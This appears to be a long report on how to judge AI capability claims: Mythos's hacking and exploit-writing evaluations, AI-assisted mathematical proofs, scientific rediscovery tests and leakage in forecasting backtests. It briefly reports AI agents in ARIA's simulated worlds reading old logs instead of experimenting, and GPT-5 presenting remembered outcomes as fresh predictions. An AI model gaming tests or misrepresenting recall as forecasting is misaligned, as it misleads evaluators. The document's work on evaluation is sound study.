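Tests by other groups support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, especially in writing exploits, but not the stronger claim that Mythos was the best choice for every kind of security work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos before the announcement. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

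Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had solved that simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the company network simulation in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos. Ten attempts are too few to rank systems with results this close, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

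The gap was wider in writing exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that existing tests counted a crash as a successful exploit, even though a crash is only an early step towards controlling a program. Their benchmark scores each step separately, using 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Mythos averaged 9.55 points out of 16 when it worked alone, against 4.30 for GPT-5.5. With occasional human hints, the scores were 9.90 and 5.51, and Mythos gained full control in 21 cases, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Separate scores for the two conditions show that hints added little to Mythos's score. Anthropic worked with the benchmark's makers to test the model, so this evidence is not fully independent.

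Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It says other people missed the jump because some were discussing an earlier version of the model, and because many of the benchmarks used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

Results on finding flaws were more mixed. Anthropic invited XBOW, a firm that tests the security of live websites, to try Mythos before its announcement. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, called the model a major advance. On XBOW's benchmark, it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. But Mythos was no longer the best when Ziegler compared models at equal estimated cost, and a cheaper model with more time could be more accurate for less money.

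By August other models had overtaken Mythos on at least one kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases in which human reviewers had confirmed 144 access-control flaws, the kind that let one user open another user's records. About 80% of the flaws Mythos reported were real, a good result, but it found only 20 of the 144 (14%). Fourteen of the 17 setups found more, and Claude Opus 5 found 38%.

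The comparison has some weaknesses. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it scored Mythos's answers by a different method. The surrounding software generally made a large difference, and one OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best setup as in its worst. A showcase of 20 correct findings would have looked impressive, but without the list of 144 flaws, nobody could have known that Mythos had missed most of the flaws on it.

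### How the larger numbers held up

Anthropic also claimed in its announcement that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, most of which no human had checked. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, objected that readers could not tell whether the showcased examples were representative without knowing how often the model's unfiltered reports were wrong.

Anthropic's first evidence was a sample of 198 reports. Contractors agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of them. In May, Anthropic reported results for 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real flaws, but confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The two measures differ, but the larger sample gave less support to the model's severity ratings.

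The software's maintainers were even less impressed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had received five findings from a Mythos scan and accepted one as a vulnerability. Garrity also found more withdrawn entries than fixed ones, and questioned whether over 90% of the findings could be valid. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities.

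Part of the disagreement is about what counts as valid. Anthropic (2026) says on its disclosure dashboard that its count of valid flaws includes those already reported and those maintainers do not intend to fix. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%, and maintainers had fixed 629. The firms review the most serious candidates first, so the 94.2% may not apply to the other 31,590.

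The dashboard is still a much better record than the April showcase. It covers failures as well as successes. When Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay on the list, so it is harder for the company to remove its mistakes quietly.

### Results that anyone can check

Readers can accept some results with almost no trust in the people who present them. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939. A polynomial map is a rule that uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then a second polynomial map can undo the first.

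A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map that has a constant determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output. Such a map has no inverse, because that output could have come from either input. Anyone with the formula can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and trying the two inputs. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

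As with the proof about non-sofic groups, failed searches do not affect the result that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The number of failures would matter to someone deciding whether to use Fable on another problem, but checking the formula cannot reveal that number or how much a human guided the search.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published on 8 September 2026, raises the question of human guidance more sharply. It shows that these equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof is too long to check quickly by hand, but a computer has checked it, and the mathematics is settled. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

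The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model.

The proof shows that OpenAI's agents could produce a correct solution, given whatever information they had. Evidence on whether they could have done so without ideas from Buckmaster and Alpöge would have to come from records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what the model received, because a computer would accept the same proof either way. The agents' success rate on equally hard problems is also unknown.

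Claims about software flaws are harder to verify than these mathematical results but easier than ordinary claims. Anyone with a working exploit and a copy of the affected program can easily check that the exploit works. A report that some code looks dangerous still needs an expert's judgement, and in November most of the candidates on Anthropic's dashboard were reports of this kind.

### What a showcase should disclose

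Readers need six facts to weigh a showcase. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could have given all six without helping an attacker. AISLE's response shows the benefit of openness. Because AISLE published its prompts and the models' full answers, Semgrep could object that the prompts gave away too much.

| Fact | What the developer should state | What Anthropic stated in April |
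|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The number of runs and targets, including failures | About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD and several hundred on FFmpeg, but no total for FreeBSD |
| Selection rule | How it chose the tasks, and which successes it decided to show | It picked examples that were especially interesting, and was limited mostly to flaws that developers had fixed |
| Hints | Everything the system received, including prompts, selected files and earlier analysis | A summary of the setup, with the main prompts paraphrased or quoted |
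| Human help | What people did after the first prompt | None for FreeBSD, and joint work on some browser attacks |
| Cost | The total for the whole search, not just the successful run | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD and roughly $10,000 for FFmpeg |
| False positives | How many of the system's unfiltered reports were wrong, and who checked them | None so far among FFmpeg memory errors, which a program can confirm automatically, and no overall rate |

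## Rediscovering results that were already known

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that use the language model Gemini 2.0 to propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. In two days the system proposed a mechanism by which certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread from one species to another. A team at Imperial College London had spent years finding that mechanism and had not yet published it.

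Biologists call these pieces of DNA cf-PICIs, short for capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands. They exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, which carries its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails, so its presence in many different species was a puzzle. The Imperial team found that the heads leave the bursting cell without tails and then attach to loose tails from various phages. Different tails allow the cf-PICI to enter different hosts.

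### What the co-scientist did

José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who led the Imperial work, explain in Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* why they tested the system on cf-PICIs. Costa had first asked it how bacteria begin conjugation, in which one cell passes DNA directly to another. It returned five hypotheses, and testing even the highest-ranked one would have taken months. Penadés realized that they could check an answer about cf-PICIs immediately, because they already knew the result.

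*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system's top-ranked hypothesis matched an unpublished mechanism. The test had one strong control. Because the mechanism was unpublished, the system could not have found it in its training data or on the web, and the team gave it none of the unpublished results.

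But much of the information needed for the answer was already public. In 2023 the team published a paper on how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The remaining step was to see that the heads could leave the cell without tails and attach to tails outside it. Penadés said the team had missed this for years because they assumed that whatever left the cell was already a complete, infectious particle.

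The people who wrote the question already knew the answer, so they knew that the puzzle had a solution and which background facts mattered. A scientist without that knowledge would have had to pick this puzzle from many others, and might have described it less helpfully. Penadés also said that the idea of a test would probably not have appealed if the conjugation hypotheses had not impressed Costa. A system that disappointed Costa might never have been tested on cf-PICIs, so the public would not have seen it fail.

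The system reached the "final picture", in which the heads combine with tails from different phages, and pointed to the two proteins that join them, but Penadés does not claim that it repeated the team's research. It did not explain how the heads and tails come together, and its output lacked many of the new ideas in the team's paper. The system also suggested that cf-PICIs might spread by conjugation. This hypothesis did not match the team's result, but the scientists saw value in it and have started to investigate it.

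Putting published facts together can be a real discovery. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes how in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by connecting two sets of papers that no publication had brought together. The co-scientist therefore deserves some credit despite the 2023 paper. Its result supports the claim that it could complete an argument when experts gave it a well-chosen question and most of the pieces were in print, but does not show that it would have found the question itself.

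Predictions that laboratories tested afterwards are better evidence of foresight than rediscoveries. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and that some inhibited tumour cells at concentrations usable in patients. The system also proposed new targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring), and tests on laboratory-grown liver tissue found an anti-scarring effect. Nobody knew these results when the system made its proposals.

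However, clinicians helped assess the drug candidates, so they deserve part of the credit. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients. Gottweis and colleagues themselves criticise an earlier system, HypoGeniC, because its developers evaluated it on retrospective data, which leaves open whether it can produce new hypotheses. The same doubt applies to the cf-PICI result.

### The Einstein test

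Programs have rediscovered scientific laws for decades. King describes an early program, BACON, that searched numerical data for constant ratios, products and differences and arrived at forms of well-known laws. Unlike BACON, a modern language model has been trained on thousands of physics textbooks, so it may only be recalling the law.

One remedy is to disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory, which kept the ether, the supposed medium for light. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the prompts used the real names and in 48% when they used invented ones. Guessing would have given 50%.

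Recall cannot fully explain this result, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two made-up cases when the names were disguised. The real names must have helped in some other way too. Disguising names also doesn't always prevent recognition. The model still got relativity right every time, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

The Einstein test removes the discovery from the training data instead. In the version published in May 2026, a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it. Developers train their system on that material alone. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the period, taking care not to hint at the solution. The system can ask for experiments that were possible at the time, and a human team supplies the results. The system passes if its solution is equivalent to the historical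 one or better.

The proposal doesn't specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. It also describes a prospective version, in which a system starts with all of today's knowledge and must make a new breakthrough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a more specific test at India's AI summit in February 2026. He proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). The model would have a head start, because text from before 1911 includes special relativity and Einstein's 1907 suggestion that gravity and acceleration have the same effects.

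Some researchers expect language models to fail the Einstein test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity from patterns in data. Zahavy thinks a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of inventing them. This argument is about how the models work, and the Einstein test would be one way to check it.

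Four months later, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that the disproof, unlike Einstein's leap, still combined ideas from the existing literature.

### Models trained on old text

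In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present what they believe is the largest model trained only on historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright.

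The team would like to know whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. The announcement reports no rediscovery of this kind, only simpler tests. In one, the team measured how probable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It gave lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

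In another test, the team showed historical models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting one, a model turned a program that encodes a message by shifting letters into one that decodes it, changing only a plus sign to a minus sign. This supports the claim that it is possible for a model trained without any text about digital computers to write a very simple program from examples.

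Levine and colleagues describe several leaks of later information into historical models, though they call such models "contamination-free by construction". A smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts. The team built a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some.

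Post-training also exposed talkie to modern influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and it was trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the graded stage, the smaller version wrote in the style of modern internet lists.

Leaks about science are harder to detect than leaks about politics, which are easy to find by asking the model who was president in 1936. Such questions might never reveal a stray footnote on nuclear fission, and if the model later drew on it, the result could look like an original idea.

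To test rediscovery directly, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to lead it to quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and included the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. Zhang reports that the model mostly failed and often just imitated the language of old physics texts. However, one output suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles the modern idea that light comes in small packets called quanta.

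According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model also includes some data from after 1900. Hla therefore trained a separate version with 3.29 billion parameters, first on only pre-1900 text and then on physics texts filtered for anachronisms. The answer about pulses would mean much less if it came from a model whose training data mentioned light quanta. Hla's *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size, uses about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity.

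The failures of these models are weak evidence about stronger systems. Levine and colleagues trained a model of the same design as Talkie on modern web text, with equal computing power. Talkie did worse on average, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor transcription is one likely reason. In their experiments, training on text from standard scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, or 70% as efficient after simple cleaning.

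The supply of old text may be a more lasting limit. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A corpus ending in 1911 would be smaller. Unless researchers learn to train capable models on less text, the Einstein test will be run on models far weaker than current ones. A failure would then be little evidence about what AI can do, though a pass would be impressive.

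### Hindsight with a clean corpus

Even if the training corpus did not contain the answer, the answer could still influence the test, because the testers know it and decide what to ask, what to show the model and what to accept.

A physicist in 1905 faced many puzzles and did not know which would lead to a new theory. A tester who asks a model about the photoelectric effect has already picked one that did. The test is a useful measure of how well the model solves a promising problem, but it doesn't measure whether the model can identify one, which was much of what made the discovery difficult. Testers could measure this too by mixing the fruitful question with others from the period that led nowhere, and asking the model which ones deserve years of work.

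The choice of observations can reveal even more. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* notes that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Lorentz suggested that objects moving through it become shorter. The experiment looks like an obvious argument for relativity only in hindsight. A prompt that lists it with two or three other anomalies tells the model which of the thousands of results available at the time to take seriously. Hla's prompt about the lift revealed still more, because the lift was part of the reasoning that led to the theory.

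Vague answers are easy to grade too generously. Someone who knows quantum theory will recognise light quanta in the statement that light breaks up into separate pulses, but the same words could describe a flickering lamp. Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect specifically predicted that brighter light of the same colour would knock out more electrons without giving each one more energy. Testers could decide beforehand which reply counts as correct, then ask the model what happens when the light gets brighter. They could also count how often the model makes equally suggestive statements that match nothing in later physics.

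Some researchers test AI models on simulations whose laws they choose, instead of on historical discoveries. Mullainathan's group gave a model several simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang, the model did learn something, but it produced a different and incorrect law for each system. The researchers could clearly tell that it had failed because they were looking for one specific law.

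Answers can leak in invented worlds too. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built simulated worlds with hidden rules for AI agents to discover. In early runs where old logs were visible, agents sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. For one of its two benchmarks, ARIA also runs each model three times in each world and reports only the best run, which favours models with erratic results.

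### Benchmarks for rediscovery

Several groups have built tests from many pieces of recent research instead of one historical breakthrough. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rediscover the findings of machine-learning papers by running their own experiments. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) asks models to guess a paper's idea from its references. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives agents scientific data without any target finding. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests whether a system can pose questions that scientists later take up.

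| Benchmark | What the system receives | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench | A research question, datasets and evaluation criteria from a published study | Conclusions that match the study's findings | The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 |
| Reconstruction | Titles and abstracts of the paper's earlier references | A proposal that matches the paper's idea | 3.4–15.0% of proposals from single models matched, and 22.9–41.6% from four models with selection |
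| TruthInsightBench | A neutral aim and the data from a published study | Well-supported claims, including ones the study never made | Four agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100 |
| Historical backtesting | Astronomy papers from before a cutoff date | Questions that later papers address or answer | Later papers answered 39% of questions built from the structure of earlier evidence, and 15% of those from a language model alone |

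FIRE-Bench hides the original experiments and conclusions, so an agent has to design its own study. In one task, the agent must find how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The original study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end. An agent that reports something else loses points, even if its finding is correct. Wang and colleagues record such cases separately and say they are rare. The agents also receive questions that have already led to a publishable result. The tests used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, among other models, so the scores do not describe the best current systems.

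Reconstruction deals more thoroughly with the possibility that a model remembers the answer. Chen and colleagues looked separately at 236 papers that first became public after all their models' knowledge cutoffs. The four-model method still matched 31.1% of the time on average across fields, compared with 36.0% for all 643 papers, so memory cannot explain most of the success.

The reference lists, however, reflect hindsight, because the papers' authors chose the references to support an idea they already had. The lists therefore leave out most of the literature that a scientist would have had to search. The scores also depend on the judges, which were language models. The judges from Anthropic and OpenAI accepted more matches than the two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM.

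TruthInsightBench uses a language model to judge, against 29 fixed criteria, whether an agent's claims have good evidence behind them, rather than whether they match the known answer. The agents kept clear records but rarely checked their conclusions, earning about 2 of 15 points for testing controls and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result on other data. All four agents used the same underlying model, so their similar scores are weak evidence about other models. The benchmark also includes only studies whose data were first confirmed to yield at least two of their main results, so agents never face data with nothing to find, though working scientists often do. TruthInsightBench also could not rule out that the model had seen the original papers in training.

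Mao is the only one of the four to test how well a system chooses questions. The system writes questions from papers published before a cutoff, the tester freezes them, and the tester then checks whether later papers took them up. In a first trial, a system wrote ten questions from astronomy papers published up to the end of 2020, and later papers took up all ten. But in a larger trial, later papers took up 73% of questions made by filling in templates at random and 96% of those from a language model alone. At those rates, later papers would take up all ten questions about 4% of the time for random templates and about 66% of the time for the language model. The first trial is therefore some evidence that the system beats random templates, but almost none that it beats a language model alone.

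It was harder for a question to get an answer than to attract attention. The language model's questions resembled the later literature most closely, but they did no better than random questions at getting answered. Mao takes this as a sign that the model had memorized which topics became popular but did not predict specific results.

The weakest part of the protocol is deciding what happened to each question. Two people labelled the same items independently, and their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading language models agreed with one another at 0.60, so comparing only the models would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were. Mao has also frozen 200 questions from four methods, dated 17 August 2026, to score against papers from 2027 to 2030. No model can have seen those papers, but unless the categories become clearer, two careful readers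 may still disagree about which questions the papers answered.

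## Testing AI forecasters on past and future events

Mao's frozen questions will take until 2030 to score. Most developers of AI forecasters want results sooner, so they run backtests, in which they ask a system to predict past events as if from an earlier date.

### How a backtest works

Suppose that in December 2026 a tester wants to know how well a model predicts politics. The tester picks an earlier date, such as 1 March 2026, and collects yes-or-no questions that people could have asked that day and whose answers are now known. The model gives a probability for each question, often using a search tool limited to pages from before 1 March. The tester then compares the probabilities with what happened.

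The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it gives 30% to an event that does not happen, it scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Its average over the two questions is 0.065. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

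A Brier score means little unless the reader also knows how hard the questions were. If only one event in twenty happens, a forecaster who always says 5% averages 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. A model that scores 0.10 on close elections may be much better than one that scores 0.05 on rare earthquakes.

A good score can also come from information that nobody had on the chosen date. Researchers call this temporal leakage. Daniel Paleka and three colleagues described several forms of it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

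### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died the next year, so a tester in 2025 could have used the question in a backtest. Nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that had the test date could infer that the answer was no.

Paleka and colleagues looked for questions of this kind in published test sets. In one set from 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answers they could have confirmed by now, whichever way they turned out.

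Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Many were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the set had this fault, though they called the judgement subjective.

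### Search engines that ignore the date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers usually rely on the search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, their ranking probably reflected later public interest.

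In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages that reveal later events. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and set the search's date limit to the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question through Google and did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about later events.

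On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major information from after the date limit, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. One page, a database of missile launches, first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. Another page had an article from 2016 and a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so the date printed on a page is not a reliable check.

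El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks helped a forecaster. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than always saying 50%. With only the pages that leaked major information or the answer itself, it scored 0.108.

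That difference of 0.134 is larger than a typical backtest would show. El Lahib and colleagues picked questions with a direct leak, and in the leaky condition the model was given only about five revealing pages. An ordinary system would have to pick out those five from dozens of harmless ones. The same model did both the grading and the forecasting, so it may have misread a page the same way twice. The test does show that a model with almost no success at forecasting these questions can look skilful if its search tool returns pages that reveal the answer.

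### What the model remembers

Even with the search tool turned off, the outcome may be in the model's training data. Testers often choose events from after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but that date is not always reliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model's responses denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They could not be sure this was a leak, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

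Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can report what they remember. They compiled 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. To measure memory, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining facts correctly, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. But it reported knowing only 38% of the full set, and it correctly answered 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. A test limited to those facts would therefore still be badly contaminated.

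Qian and colleagues also told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier. The share of questions on which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The model was still using remembered outcomes and now presented them as predictions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* also found that such instructions do not remove knowledge.

Stated cutoffs can also be too late. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance for events after mid-2021. The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff or the one the model gives when asked, since a model's weights cannot contain information about events after its release. But the developer can add later facts to the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The reported instructions for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned President Trump's inauguration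 in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

### Copying people's forecasts

A model can also do well by repeating people's predictions. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that was trained on the betting pages, or could find them, could copy the users' odds instead of making its own forecast, which would make a developer's claim that it "matches the human crowd" circular.

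Seeing market odds does not reveal the outcome to a model, and human forecasters look at them too. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving the model the odds openly and measuring how much it improves on them. Few backtests do this, and the same issue came up again in the live contests of 2026.

### Separating memory from recent knowledge

The standard test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, testers conclude that it remembered them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this test flags models that cannot have remembered anything.

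Researchers scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a live forecasting contest. Every question had resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff of the model answering it. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the human crowd. Such a gap is usually interpreted as a sign of contamination.

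The explanation is that knowledge goes stale. A model knows most about the period close to its cutoff, so it can predict events soon after the cutoff better than later ones without having seen data from either period. The stated cutoffs could have been wrong, but all the gaps collapsed when Zhang and Stadie scored the five models over the same months, which supports their view that the cutoffs were sound.

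They also proved that scores alone cannot show how much of a model's accuracy comes from leakage. The observed error is the error the model would have made without leakage, minus the amount leakage removed. Suppose a model's error averages 0.10 on events from before its cutoff. Without leakage, its error might also have been 0.10, or it might have been 0.25, with memory removing 0.15. Both explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes, and so does every other leakage value between 0 and 0.90. Adding questions measures the 0.10 more precisely but does not narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either, because the model might have done worse on the older questions without it.

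The tester therefore needs information from outside the backtest, such as a reliable date for the model's training cutoff. The model's background knowledge should become outdated gradually, while its memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date is a sign of leakage. This test measures leakage only for events close to the cutoff, and a delay between an event and its appearance in the training data would make the rise less sudden.

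The other source is a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before any of these events, scores 0.17 and 0.22, so it got worse by 0.05 without any leakage. If the newer model would also have got worse by 0.05 without leakage, then leakage accounts for the other 0.03 of the 0.08 difference between its scores, and its corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.15.

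The older model's performance has to change with time in the same way, though it doesn't have to be equally good. This is hard to check, and a weak model makes leakage look bigger than it is, because it gains little from recent knowledge. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared Qwen3.5-35B with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar profile. The leakage estimate rose to 0.055 when they replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

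### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also derived a formula for how much leakage improves a single forecast. They assumed that memory pulls the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome:

inflation = honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a probability of 0.4 to an event that then happened. Its Brier score would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, it says 0.7 and scores 0.09. This improvement of 0.27 is three quarters of the 0.36 that perfect memory would give. In general, moving a fraction k of the way to the truth gives k(2 − k) of the maximum improvement, so even a 30% move gives 51% of it. A leak can therefore improve a model's score even if the model can't recite the answer.

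The gain from leakage also depends on how surprising the event was. If a model without leakage would have assigned a probability of 0.9 to an event that happened, its Brier score would have been 0.01, so remembering the outcome can improve the score by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most with events that few people expected, and correct forecasts of those events are the most likely to impress a reader.

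Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They further trained two copies of an open model on news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the outcomes, and the second copy's articles were the same with the outcomes removed, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only the first could remember the answers.

The copy with the answers did better, and its advantage grew with the number of articles about each question. One article improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

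The jump at the cutoff was a less accurate guide, at 0.052 when the true average gain was 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". Training on them shifted the model's forecasts toward "no", which made its forecasts on later questions worse and so enlarged the jump. Such a jump shows that training on outcomes changed the model's forecasts, but it may overstate how much the model gained on each question.

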